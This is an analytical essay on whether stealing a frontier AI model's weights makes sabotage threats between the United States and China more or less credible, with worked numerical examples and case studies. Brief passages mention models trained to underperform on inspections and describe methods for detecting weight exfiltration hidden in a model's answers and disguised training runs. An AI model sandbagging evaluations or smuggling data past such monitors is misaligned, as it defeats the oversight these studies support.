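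The owner must therefore threaten what the thief needs to use the model: chips, electricity and skilled people. It could attack a data centre's power supply or cooling, or interrupt deliveries of chips. It could also prosecute or sanction staff, deny them visas, or offer them better jobs. Attacks on power and cooling affect more than deleting a file would. Most are also conspicuous, which puts them one rung above theft on the escalation ladder, so an owner that answers a secret theft this way escalates with its first response.

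How well such attacks would work depends on what the thief is doing. Running a model for intelligence analysts or hackers takes relatively few chips, and a government could spread them among data centres that also serve banks and shoppers. An attack would then hurt many bystanders, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish everyday AI services from destabilizing projects. A recursion or a large training run is harder to spread out and needs far more power. The owner could therefore do more against a thief that tries to get ahead with the stolen model than against one that merely uses it. This suits the proposal fairly well, since its aim is for states to deter thieves that try to get ahead.

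There may be a gentler way to threaten a thief's chips. Hendrycks and colleagues propose chips that stop working unless their supplier regularly renews an authorisation, much as Apple can disable a stolen iPhone. The proposal is aimed at smugglers, but a supplier country could in principle withhold authorisation from a state that misused a stolen model. This threat would only work on new chips with the feature, and a thief that expected it would buy older chips or make its own.

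Theft also creates a difficulty for third states that fear the model. Before the theft they could concentrate on one project, but afterwards they have to worry about projects in two countries, and disabling the owner's data centres might simply give the thief the lead.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in April 2025 by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, contains the best-known story of such a theft. An invented American company, OpenBrain, leads the field. China falls behind mainly because it has too few chips, so it sends all the new ones it can make or smuggle to a single site, which has about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power, roughly as much as one top American company. In early 2027 OpenBrain builds AI agents that dramatically speed up its research. China, now losing ground in software too, steals the agents' weights.

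The American president responds by authorising cyberattacks on DeepCent, China's leading AI company. The attacks do little immediate damage, because China has moved much of its computing to the protected site and cut it off from outside networks. DeepCent starts using the stolen model to speed up its own research.

Several features of the story fit the analysis above. The Americans target the company that will use the file rather than trying to delete the file itself, and they find that the company has protected its machines. China has fewer chips than the United States but has put enough of them in one place to compete with OpenBrain.

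The motives fit the proposal less well. In the scenario, the United States attacks in retaliation for the theft, whereas the proposal would have it attack to prevent something worse. The United States could justify its attack that way, since the stolen model is good at AI research and China intends to use it for that. But OpenBrain is further ahead in using AI for AI research, so by the proposal's logic China has at least as good a reason to sabotage OpenBrain. China steals the model instead, so theft replaces sabotage by China and provokes it from the United States.

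The scenario isn't evidence of what governments would do, because Kokotajlo and his colleagues decided how the president would react and whether the cyberattacks would succeed. They could have had the president impose sanctions instead. The scenario does show that the sequence is coherent, and it gives rough estimates of quantities such as how much computing power a thief might need to compete.

### Known cases up to late 2026

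There is little public evidence that anyone has stolen a frontier model's weights. Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* (Reuters, autumn 2026) reports that few cases of stolen weights are known at all. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' select committee on China, had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their weights. Khanna warned that China could erase America's lead in AI with one click, and that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all humanity.

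A senior member of the committee had to write to the companies, which suggests that even Congress lacked a good record. The shortage of known cases is only weak evidence that thefts are rare. A thief has no reason to announce its success, the owner still has its model and so may not notice the theft, and a company that does discover one may prefer not to tell its customers.

The best-documented theft of AI secrets involved computing infrastructure, not model weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, removed more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between May 2022 and April 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026). The documents described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. Ding founded a company in China to build similar systems. Mint's *500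 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a company document about Google's platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". That knowledge could be as useful as a model to a state short of computing power.

The case also shows how hard it can be to prove that a government is behind a theft. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended at the time that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, even though they had a named thief, the files and an application to a Chinese state-backed talent programme. An intelligence agency can advise a president without proof beyond reasonable doubt, but a government that wants other countries to accept its reasons for sabotage needs evidence it can show them.

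The punishments were modest. The judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, above the standard range of up to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* The American government then sanctioned Chinese entities with ties to him, as Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* attributes the sanctions to the State Department and notes that Ding is appealing his conviction.

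American officials have made much broader accusations about imitation. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies said, for example, that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. The companies allegedly used a grey market of intermediaries to disguise where their requests came from. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar complaints earlier.

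The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew, which is a weaker charge than saying it gave the orders. The House Homeland Security Committee went further in November, in a joint report with the House select committee on China. The two chairmen wrote in the foreword that Beijing was "using stolen intelligence to close the gap". They also rejected the assumption that Chinese models remain safely six months behind in cybersecurity. An American developer had reported that the newest model from Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

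Nobody can say how much of this progress came from imitation and how much from Chinese researchers' own work. If imitation contributed a lot, this is the closest thing so far to a real example of a rival catching up by copying. The American government responded with advice to companies, sanctions and trade rules, but no publicly known sabotage. That is consistent with the proposal, which gives an owner little reason to attack a rival that has only narrowed the gap. But it is a weak test of the proposal, because no Chinese company appeared close to dominance and a covert attack might not have become public.

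The strongest measures concerned chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule on chip sales to data centres abroad that rent out computing power. The rule restricts sales to such data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) describes the purpose as stopping Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely. The rule limits what a company can do with a model, however the company obtained it, but it also closes a gap in existing export controls, so it is not simply a punishment for imitation.

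Chinese developers seem to be feeling the pressure. Later that month The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reported that the American government and American AI companies were both clamping down on methods the developers had long relied on. China had already threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its AI models, as *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported in September. Even these fairly mild responses to copying can start an exchange of penalties.

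One recommended defence looks a little like covert sabotage. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise American companies to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the answers are less useful for training. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), a company can limit the reasoning it shows, vary the style of its answers, or switch a suspected customer to a weaker model without saying so. The imitator then trains on worse data and may not know why its own model performs poorly. The proposal includes poisoning a rival's training data among its examples of sabotage, but here the company changes only what it sends from its own servers, and the imitator can avoid the damage by not copying. The risk is mainly to honest customers, who would also get worse answers if the company mistook them for imitators.

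## Whether theft makes sabotage threats more credible

A threat of sabotage deters a rival only if the rival believes it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI, divides credibility into capability and will in *Refining MAIM* (2025), its critique of the proposal. A state needs the technical means to carry out its threat and the resolve to do so despite the expected retaliation. Theft can increase capability, because a state that has broken into an AI company to copy a model may also be able to sabotage the company's work. It can also reduce will, because a state that already has the model has less reason to carry out the sabotage.

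A simple test combines the two. A state carries out its threat if

q × L > C

where q is the chance that sabotage works, L is the loss the state expects if the rival's project continues, and C is the expected cost of retaliation. Multiplying q by L gives the loss that sabotage would prevent on average. The state risks retaliation even if the sabotage fails, so C is not multiplied by q.

The test is crude because it treats sabotage as either a complete success or a complete failure, and because it assumes that leaders weigh gains against losses when they may simply refuse to attack another great power in peacetime. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) points out that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation from current relations between the United States and China, and that most past sabotage of rivals' military technology happened in wartime. Still,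 the test helps show whether a theft makes sabotage threats more or less credible.

How well a threat deters a model's owner depends on the owner's own estimate of these numbers, which may be wrong. If a thief copies the model unnoticed, the thief may lose most of its interest in sabotage while the owner still fears an attack. The threat then deters as well as before, although the thief might no longer carry it out. Conversely, a thief that has secretly found an excellent way to wreck a training run has a higher q, but this does not deter an owner that doesn't know about it.

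### Access as a signal

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that states can make credible threats of sabotage, partly because nobody knows whether the attacks would work. A developer can rebuild a damaged data centre or move its training elsewhere. A theft removes some of this uncertainty, because an intruder that has copied a model's weights has already beaten the defences built to protect them. It has probably also learned how the company's systems fit together, and so what to target. It can test some kinds of tampering on its copy before trying them on the original.

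That is a reasonable case for thinking that theft raises q, but theft is weaker evidence of an ability to sabotage than it seems. Reading a file usually takes fewer permissions than altering it, and copying weights is no evidence that a state could disable a power plant or damage chips.

A more serious difficulty is that the access can deter the owner only if the owner knows about it, and an owner that knows will try to remove it. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, call this the cyber commitment problem and conclude that cyber operations are much better for "winning than warning". A state can show off its nuclear missiles because a rival that has seen them still can't stop them all. A cyberattack relies on flaws that the victim would fix if it knew about them. The Stuxnet worm took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and engineers patched the flaws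 it used within weeks of its discovery. An attacker therefore can't give enough detail to convince the victim without revealing what to repair, and a vague threat sounds like a bluff.

AI companies can also fix a particular security hole quickly, as Anthropic did when it learned of its contractors' unauthorised access. An intruder who loses access this way could have a lower q than before the theft.

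Gartzke and Lindsay allow some exceptions. Some attacks are hard to undo in the time available, for example if the attacker has hidden devices inside hardware. A state can also gain a reputation for skill, as the United States probably did when the world learned of Stuxnet, and rivals may then be more cautious in general. This second exception applies quite well to theft. A company that has lost a model to Chinese intelligence may fix the flaw and still expect the same people to find another.

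A government that has broken into a rival's laboratory must therefore decide whether to let the rival know. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) suggests that it should consider how unusual the capability is and how easily the rival could counter it. In the 1960s the United States was good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret because the Soviet Union could make them quieter. After a spy ring gave the secret away, the United States took years to recover part of the ability. In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration released its intercepts of Soviet air-defence radio to show that Moscow was lying about having shot down a Korean airliner. Other ways of listening existed, and the Soviet air-defence forces were unlikely to overhaul their communications quickly. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long 2020) finds that, in general, states are readier to signal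 a secret capability when they might be able to duplicate it and when the rival may not be able to respond.

AI companies resemble both of these cases, because a company can patch a single flaw in a day but may need years to build security that keeps out the best intelligence agencies. A thief with several independent ways in could reveal one of them and still credibly threaten sabotage. If it had only one, it would do better to keep it secret, and then its access wouldn't deter anybody.

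Green and Long also describe a partial solution: revealing what a capability can do while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that American stealth aircraft were a real threat, while allegedly feeding it false information about the technology. As late as 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth. A thief could try something similar by showing that it knew things about an unreleased model that only someone with the weights could know, without saying how it got the weights.

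But the owner would also learn from this that the thief has a copy, and therefore has less to fear from the owner's project. A state that wants its threats believed would do better to leave the model alone and prove only that it can get in. Even that might not work perfectly, because the owner couldn't be sure that the intruder hadn't taken a copy.

A discovered theft has a different effect on sabotage that a state means to keep secret. *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) uses a mathematical model based on Stuxnet to study attacks that the victim mistakes for its own failures. Up to 10 per cent of Iran's centrifuges might have failed in normal use, but the rate at the Natanz plant rose to perhaps more than 20 per cent. Iranian officials didn't know why and fired some of their own nuclear scientists. In the mathematical model, such doubt can help persuade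 a government to give up a project, provided that doing so also brings relief from a burden such as sanctions.

The effect weakens as the victim becomes more confident that its rival can carry out such attacks, because it then blames the rival for its failures and thinks better of its own engineers. In the extreme case, the saboteur gains nothing from the attacks but has to continue them, since stopping would encourage the victim further.

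If an AI company catches a foreign intelligence service copying its model, it may start to suspect sabotage whenever a training run goes badly. This suspicion may make the state's open threats more credible, since they work only if the company believes sabotage is possible. But it may also make hidden sabotage less discouraging, because the company is less likely to conclude from a failed run that its method doesn't work.

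### A worked example

A stolen copy also lowers L, and an example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose China is behind and threatens to sabotage an American project. It puts its loss if the project continues at 100, its chance of successful sabotage at 0.3 and the harm from retaliation at 20.

| Situation | q | L | q × L | Credible if C is 20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any theft | 0.3 | 100 | 30 | Yes |
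| China has copied the model and still has access | 0.5 | 30 | 15 | No |
| A recursion has made the copy obsolete | 0.5 | 80 | 40 | Yes |
| The copy is obsolete and China has lost its access | 0.15 | 80 | 12 | No |

Before the theft, China can expect sabotage to prevent a loss of 30 while causing it a loss of 20, so its threat is credible. China learns more about the American systems from the theft, but it also gains most of what it feared the United States would have alone. It still faces a loss of 30 from dangers that copying doesn't remove, such as the United States losing control of its AI or having more chips. Although China is now better at sabotage, it no longer has enough reason to attempt it.

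Theft strengthens a threat only if it raises q by a larger factor than it lowers L. In the example, q would have to exceed two-thirds for the threat to remain credible after the theft, and sabotage would have to be certain to work for the threat to be as strong as before. The result depends heavily on how much the copy is worth. If the copy lowered L only to 60, the product of q and L would again be 30, and the threat would be as strong as before the theft.

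As the copy ages, L rises again, and if China keeps its access, its threat becomes credible once L passes 40. In that case, theft would open a temporary gap in deterrence, and the United States could push ahead with little fear of Chinese sabotage until the copy was sufficiently out of date. A recursion could make the copy out of date very quickly.

If the United States has discovered the theft and shut China out, the gap may never close. With q at 0.15, L would have to rise above 133, which is more than China feared losing before it stole anything. This is probably the most dangerous of the four situations, because China faces nearly the whole threat it faced at the start and has half the chance of stopping it covertly. It might give in or turn to methods that don't need network access, such as missiles or a blockade of chip supplies. Those threats still work when made public, and stealing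 a model does little to affect how believable they are.

For American threats against China, L moves the other way, because the United States has more to fear from a Chinese project that has just received a frontier model. A theft can therefore make the thief's threats less credible and the owner's more credible.

### Waiting to steal the result

The possibility of theft can weaken a sabotage threat even if nothing has been stolen. According to Barnett and Scher, deterrence by sabotage largely requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep out non-state groups but weak enough for governments to watch and sabotage each other's projects. Such projects are also weak enough for governments to steal from. A state that can threaten covert sabotage will therefore often have theft as a milder option, and its rival will know this.

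With the numbers above, sabotage before any theft gives China an average benefit of 30 and a loss of 20, for a net gain of 10. Suppose China also has a 70 per cent chance of stealing the model, and that success would cut its expected loss from 100 to 30. Theft is then worth 49 on average. China would prefer it to sabotage unless it expected to lose more than 39 from retaliation for the theft, which seems unlikely for copying a file. The threat of sabotage passes the simple test, but an American government that had done the same calculation might reasonably expect China to steal instead.

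China might even want the American project to continue, because the United States would pay for the chips, the electricity and the failed experiments, and China could copy the result. If so, China would not deter the United States, which has no reason to slow down for a rival that wants it to finish.

Waiting to steal is risky, though, because a developer close to superintelligence might cut itself off from outside networks just when a copy would be most valuable. The thief might also arrive after a recursion had advanced several generations beyond anything it could use. And if the owner lost control of its AI, a copy would give no protection. A state that took these risks seriously would steal early and keep sabotage in reserve, so its threats would still be somewhat credible late in the race.

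### Whether theft prevents domination

Wildeford and Delaney go further and question whether L is large even before a theft. They argue that a superintelligence would be a file like any other model, so China could probably steal it and avoid being dominated. They also expect rivals to be able to harden their nuclear forces enough to survive an AI-assisted first strike. If they are right, no state has much reason to risk war over another's AI project, and threats to do so aren't very credible.

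Part of their case is that the American lead is short. They put it at about six months in 2025, and most estimates in months have stayed close to that. The research organisation Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. CAISI (2026), the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts China's best models six and a half months behind in late 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in November that the gap could reach nine months as export controls and the crackdown on distillation took effect.

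The gap looks much smaller on other measures. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reports that, according to Stanford University's AI Index, the difference in performance is "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3 per cent in October on a set of tests called LiveBench, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. But only three of the top 15 models on those tests were Chinese.

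These figures don't necessarily contradict the estimates in months, because a few percentage points can represent a long time when the best models are near full marks. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent on one mathematics competition, but on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 44. DeepSeek's own choice of tests made its model look only about two months behind. CAISI committed to its tests in advance and kept some of them private, so its estimate of eight months deserves more weight, although CAISI belongs to one of the two competing governments.

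A lead of six to nine months means a successful theft today would give China roughly that much progress at once. A lead this small also seems to support Wildeford and Delaney, since few people would call the United States dominant because of it. But the estimates mostly compare released models. An American company that kept its best model for its own research could be further ahead than the estimates show.

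The defender of the proposal who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's essay concedes that states would have less reason to sabotage each other if the gap in capabilities were sure to stay small, but warns that a recursion could turn a short delay into a very large gap. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on the possibility of doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or even a month. A seven-month lag would equal almost six years of progress at today's pace in the first case, and 70 years in the second. Nobody knows whether research could go that fast or for how long, but even a much smaller acceleration would make a seven-month lag matter far more than it does now.

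This is a good reply to the argument from small gaps, and it also weakens the argument from theft. If the owner's research speeds up tenfold after a theft, a year later the stolen copy is ten years behind at today's pace of research. To keep up, the thief has to steal again or start its own recursion.

A thief that tried this would be short of chips. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. If research speed depended only on computing power, and each country used all of its chips on the same model, the United States would need about three weeks to do what took China a year. That exaggerates the American advantage, because American chips are spread among competing companies and more chips don't speed up research in proportion. Barnett and Scher also suggest that a state with AIs that can automate AI research might reach dangerous capabilities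 very quickly even with limited computing power. Still, theft closes the gap in models but not in chips. It probably prevents domination while progress is gradual, but offers much less protection in the situation the proposal was written for.

### Expected theft and the value of racing

The risk of theft may also discourage a state from racing, even without a threat of sabotage. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a state values sole possession of superintelligence at 100 and shared possession at 20, and thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that its rival will steal the model. Its expected gain is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20, or 44. If the expense and danger of racing amount to a loss of 50, the state would race if its model were safe from theft, but not at this level of risk.

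The fear of losing a race shrinks in a similar way. A state that expects to lose 100 if its rival alone has superintelligence, but has a 70 per cent chance of stealing it and gaining 20 instead, faces an average loss of only 16. States often race because they are afraid of what will happen if they don't, so reducing that fear may matter more than shrinking the prize for winning. If two rivals each know that the other could steal from them, they can't expect to win outright and don't need to panic about coming second.

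The threat of theft is deterrence by denial, and in some respects it works better than sabotage. It doesn't require anyone to attack a data centre, and it is easy to believe because the thief benefits from carrying it out. So even if being able to steal makes a state's threats of sabotage less credible, the state keeps some influence over its rival.

There are several reasons not to rely on it. The owner may respond to the risk of theft by improving its security. With these numbers, each ten-point cut in the chance of theft adds 8 to the expected gain, so reducing the chance from 70 to 20 per cent raises the gain to 84 and makes racing attractive again. A recursion has much the same effect if it soon makes the stolen copy obsolete. If the owner keeps an advantage worth 80 after a theft, the expected gain is 86 even when the chance of theft is still 70 per cent.

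Private companies also run most frontier AI projects, and they care more about customers than about global dominance. An American company might lose very little business to a stolen copy kept in a Chinese government laboratory. MIRI adds that governments may let their companies keep working towards superintelligence because they fear that intervening would ruin any chance they have of winning. Theft might make a president less eager to start a national project but not slow the companies at all.

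### Sabotage that only delays

MIRI's main objection to the proposal is that sabotage delays a project without stopping it. Developers watch a model's performance closely throughout training, so they would probably notice interference and could return to the last good version. Attacks on hardware would be unlikely to reach all of it. Stuxnet, for example, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have hit. AI chips are spread over many sites, differ in design and belong to different organisations, and an operator that saw an attack spreading could turn off the power. MIRI thinks it would also be hard to hit enough of the chips with missiles or drones.

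Its evidence includes two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which people play governments and companies in an imagined AI race. The American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both sides then carried on more slowly. The essay reports no game in which even unrestricted espionage, cyberattacks or missile strikes halted AI development, though it describes the sample as small. The result also depends on what the organisers decided sabotage could do, so the games are better evidence about how players choose to behave than about how much damage real attacks would cause. The players were evidently willing to use sabotage, but it did not deter their rivals from continuing.

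A credible threat can still fail to deter. Suppose sabotage has a 90 per cent chance of working but would only delay the rival, and the delay would spare the saboteur a quarter of a loss of 100. Sabotage would then prevent a loss of 22.5 on average, so it would be just worth carrying out if the saboteur lost 20 by doing so. The rival should believe the threat, but if it hopes to dominate the world, it may well accept the delay and race anyway. Deterring such a rival would also take some punishment, and MIRI warns that attacks on targets unrelated to AI would be much more likely to escalate. MIRI accepts, however, that cautious leaders might hold back if they thought they would probably lose a very large investment.

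Delay may be enough for Hendrycks and Khoja, who only want MAIM to hold for some years, and that seems a fair standard. A year's delay could be very valuable if governments used it to negotiate, but not if they spent it repairing data centres and preparing the next attack, as the players in MIRI's games seem to have done.

A stolen copy of a rival's model makes delaying that rival more useful. A state that is seven months behind has to delay its rival by seven months just to catch up. If it has recently stolen the rival's best model, a delay of a few weeks might put it ahead, at least until the rival used its greater number of chips to regain the lead. Theft and limited sabotage therefore work better together than either does alone. But the model's owner has reason to see the combination as a bid for the lead, and the saboteur can no longer claim very convincingly that it was only defending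 itself.

To hold a rival back for years, a state would have to sabotage it repeatedly. Barnett and Scher ask whether this is possible, because the victim learns from each attack and the state may eventually run out of methods that work. If a state could make four independent attempts, each with a 30 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 76 per cent. If the victim learned from each attempt, so that the chances fell from 30 to 20, 10 and 5 per cent, that figure would drop to 52 per cent. A state that keeps stealing models may find new ways in to replace those it has used up. But it would have to avoid getting caught, since an owner that discovers a theft is likely to close the same routes that a saboteur would need.

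## Whether states could see enough to act

A state that wants to sabotage a dangerous AI project first has to find it and recognise that it is dangerous. Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that MAIM depends on the United States and China being able to do this, and that both would be prone to fail.

Arnold distinguishes two kinds of failure. A government might miss a project that lets its rival dominate, for instance because its spies overlooked a powerful new model design, or it might attack a harmless project. In one of his examples, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, and American officials mistake this for a race to superintelligence.

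Theft affects both kinds of failure. A state that steals a rival's model can test it directly, but the theft makes the thief's progress harder for everyone else to see.

### Why capabilities are hard to judge

Arnold thinks the proposal relies too heavily on watching chips, computing power and data centres. Better algorithms, model designs or uses of data can matter as much, and satellites can't detect them. His example is DeepSeek's R1 model, which appeared in January 2025 and cost considerably less to develop than leading American models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Missing R1 did little harm because it did not put China ahead, but the US agencies that missed it would also have to notice a breakthrough that put China ahead.

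MIRI points out that even developers can't predict what their models will be able to do, such as how good the next one will be at finding flaws in software. A model can improve considerably after its main training, through further training or software that lets it use tools and work on long tasks. A foreign government has to judge all this at a distance, and even if its spies read the engineers' messages, they would learn what the engineers expect, which may be wrong.

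A developer's own government may not know much more. According to the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, a June 2026 executive order lets the American government test top models only if companies volunteer them. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* warns that policymakers could see less and less of the most capable systems, which companies may keep for their own research.

Arnold thinks China currently has the easier task, because security at Western developers is lax and an authoritarian state can watch its own people more closely for spies. American intelligence has one advantage, because leading Chinese companies increasingly publish their models. Anyone can test a published model, though it may not be the company's best.

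### Missed projects and false alarms

An example with invented numbers shows why even good intelligence can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 5 per cent of suspected projects are dangerous. An intelligence agency catches 80 per cent of these and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. For every 1,000 suspected projects, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
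| Dangerous | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The agency is right about almost 90 per cent of the projects, but only 40 of its 135 alarms (about 30 per cent) are correct. Harmless projects so outnumber dangerous ones that a small error rate among them produces more alarms than all the dangerous projects do. A real agency would watch far fewer projects, but the proportions would be the same.

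A state should therefore hesitate to attack on a single alarm. In the earlier example of China's threat before any theft, sabotage prevented an average loss of 30 and led to a loss of 20 from retaliation. Those figures assumed the American project was certainly dangerous. If China were only 30 per cent sure of that, sabotage would prevent an average loss of 9, less than the loss from retaliation. China would have to be at least two-thirds sure for an attack to make sense.

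Frightened leaders may not wait for stronger evidence. If they value the loss from a rival's dominance at 1,000 instead of 100, an attack prevents an expected loss of about 90 even when the alarm is probably false. This is the most worrying version of Arnold's objection, because the governments that take the danger most seriously would also be the most willing to attack on weak evidence.

The agency could demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but it would miss more dangerous projects. If it flagged only 2 per cent of harmless projects and caught half of the dangerous ones, 57 per cent of its alarms would be correct, but it would miss 25 dangerous projects instead of 10. It could also wait for more information. Arnold doubts there would be time, since a breakthrough might come too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja think most projections allow months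 or years. If they are right, the agency could check an alarm several times before its government has to decide.

Alarms would also become more reliable as dangerous projects became more common. If 20 per cent of suspected projects were dangerous, two-thirds of alarms would be correct at the original error rates. Intelligence may therefore be least reliable early in a race, when states could most easily avoid a mistake by waiting.

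### What a stolen copy reveals

A state that has stolen a rival's weights can test what the model can do instead of guessing from chips and electricity use. Barnett and Scher suggest, among other actions, that governments gain access to foreign models, possibly through espionage, to evaluate them.

A state that steals a model may be able to examine it more thoroughly than an invited inspector could. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain that a good evaluation may require repeated experiments and further training on the model, with direct access to its weights. Few governments would let foreign officials do that. An inspector must also check that the host has supplied the right model and hasn't trained it to do badly on tests. Such deception is less likely with a stolen copy, because the owner did not prepare it for inspection,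 although the model might still underperform without having been trained to.

In the example, this would help most with the 95 harmless projects that set off alarms. If a state tested a stolen copy of a rival's best model and found that it could not do research without constant human help, the state would have good reason to call off an attack. Theft could then prevent sabotage, whether or not the copy helped the thief catch up.

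But a copy shows only what the model was like on the day of the theft. The owner keeps training it and building tools around it, so a reassuring test result may be out of date within months. The weights also don't show how many copies the owner is running or what they are doing, so a thief can't tell from the weights alone whether the owner has begun using the model for an intelligence recursion. The thief would also need to know what was happening in the owner's data centres, which is the kind of information that ordinary espionage provides.

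A further problem with stealing a model to monitor a rival is that the thief ends up with a working model, whereas photographing a missile doesn't give a spy the missile. Arnold sees only "a fine line" between spying to monitor a rival's progress and stealing its secrets to get there first. An owner that discovers the theft can't know which the thief intended, and a thief that wanted only to test the model may change its mind once it sees how good the model is. Spying on a developer's plans and data centres would therefore alarm the owner less, and would often tell a state more about whether it needed to act.

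### Theft and the missing training run

Governments watching for a rival's progress mostly expect to see a large training run, which occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months and uses a great deal of electricity. A state that steals a finished model doesn't need such a run, so its rivals may think it is still half a year behind when it has already caught up.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that training can be easy to spot for anyone who can measure a data centre's electricity use. It tests a detector that examines power readings in five-minute windows while the operator tries to disguise the training. In one set of results, the detector caught 68 per cent of day-long runs within an hour, 95 per cent within three hours and all of them within six. These results are early, since the study tested four of the eight disguises on a single chip and the other four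 on no hardware. Some other work also resembles training closely enough to trigger the detector. Even a perfect training detector would miss a thief that only ran the stolen model without training it further.

Similarly, satellites can miss small data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre must be to escape detection, measuring size in H100s, an advanced Nvidia chip. At 10,000 chips, a data centre draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size, so it is still mostly detectable. At 1,000, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket. At 100, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container.

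Scher and Thiergart give more than 64 cutting-edge chips as an example of a high requirement for running a model. If a stolen model needs about that many, one container could hold enough chips to run it. Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate for large sites comes from a single analysis of public information, so intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But the estimate assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hidden facilities with even 10,000 to 100,000 chips can't be ruled out, though the largest would be difficult to conceal.

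A thief can run its copy among ordinary services in known data centres, so it has no buildings to hide. It can also keep releasing its own weaker models so that its progress looks unchanged. Arnold expects states to spread false information about their progress anyway, to avoid sabotage.

A recursion, or training a much better successor, would be harder to hide. Rivals could notice it, but with less warning, because the thief would have skipped the training run that normally comes first. In the example, suppose that half of the dangerous projects used stolen models and that the agency couldn't see them. It would catch 20 dangerous projects instead of 40 and miss 30 instead of 10, and only 17 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

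The owner of a stolen model can guess better than anyone what the thief now has, but only if it knows about the theft. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on insider threats, notes that organisations tend to underestimate how many spies they employ because they treat a lack of evidence of spies as proof that there are none. The best spies may never be found. An owner that didn't know about the theft would judge its rival by the models the rival had built itself, and could miss a project as advanced as its own.

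Owners can monitor some of the routes by which a model's weights could be stolen. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) deals with a thief who hides pieces of the weights in the model's answers. The company records every answer and uses a trusted copy of the model, on an isolated server, to reproduce a random sample of them. Suspicious differences may mean that someone is smuggling data out. This could warn the owner during the theft, but it would not catch an employee who copied the weights by another route, or find a copy that had already been stolen.

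States can also raise false alarms by mistaking a rival's own progress for theft. If a Chinese company with few chips suddenly released a much better model, American officials might conclude that it had stolen one. DeepSeek's R1 shows that such a company may instead have found a method that needs less computing power.

### Threats and inspections

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state with poor visibility into a rival's AI projects can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so it doesn't have to depend on spies alone. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state can't believably threaten to sabotage a project for crossing a red line unless it could tell that the line had been crossed. A state that needs inspections to tell therefore can't use the threat to obtain them.

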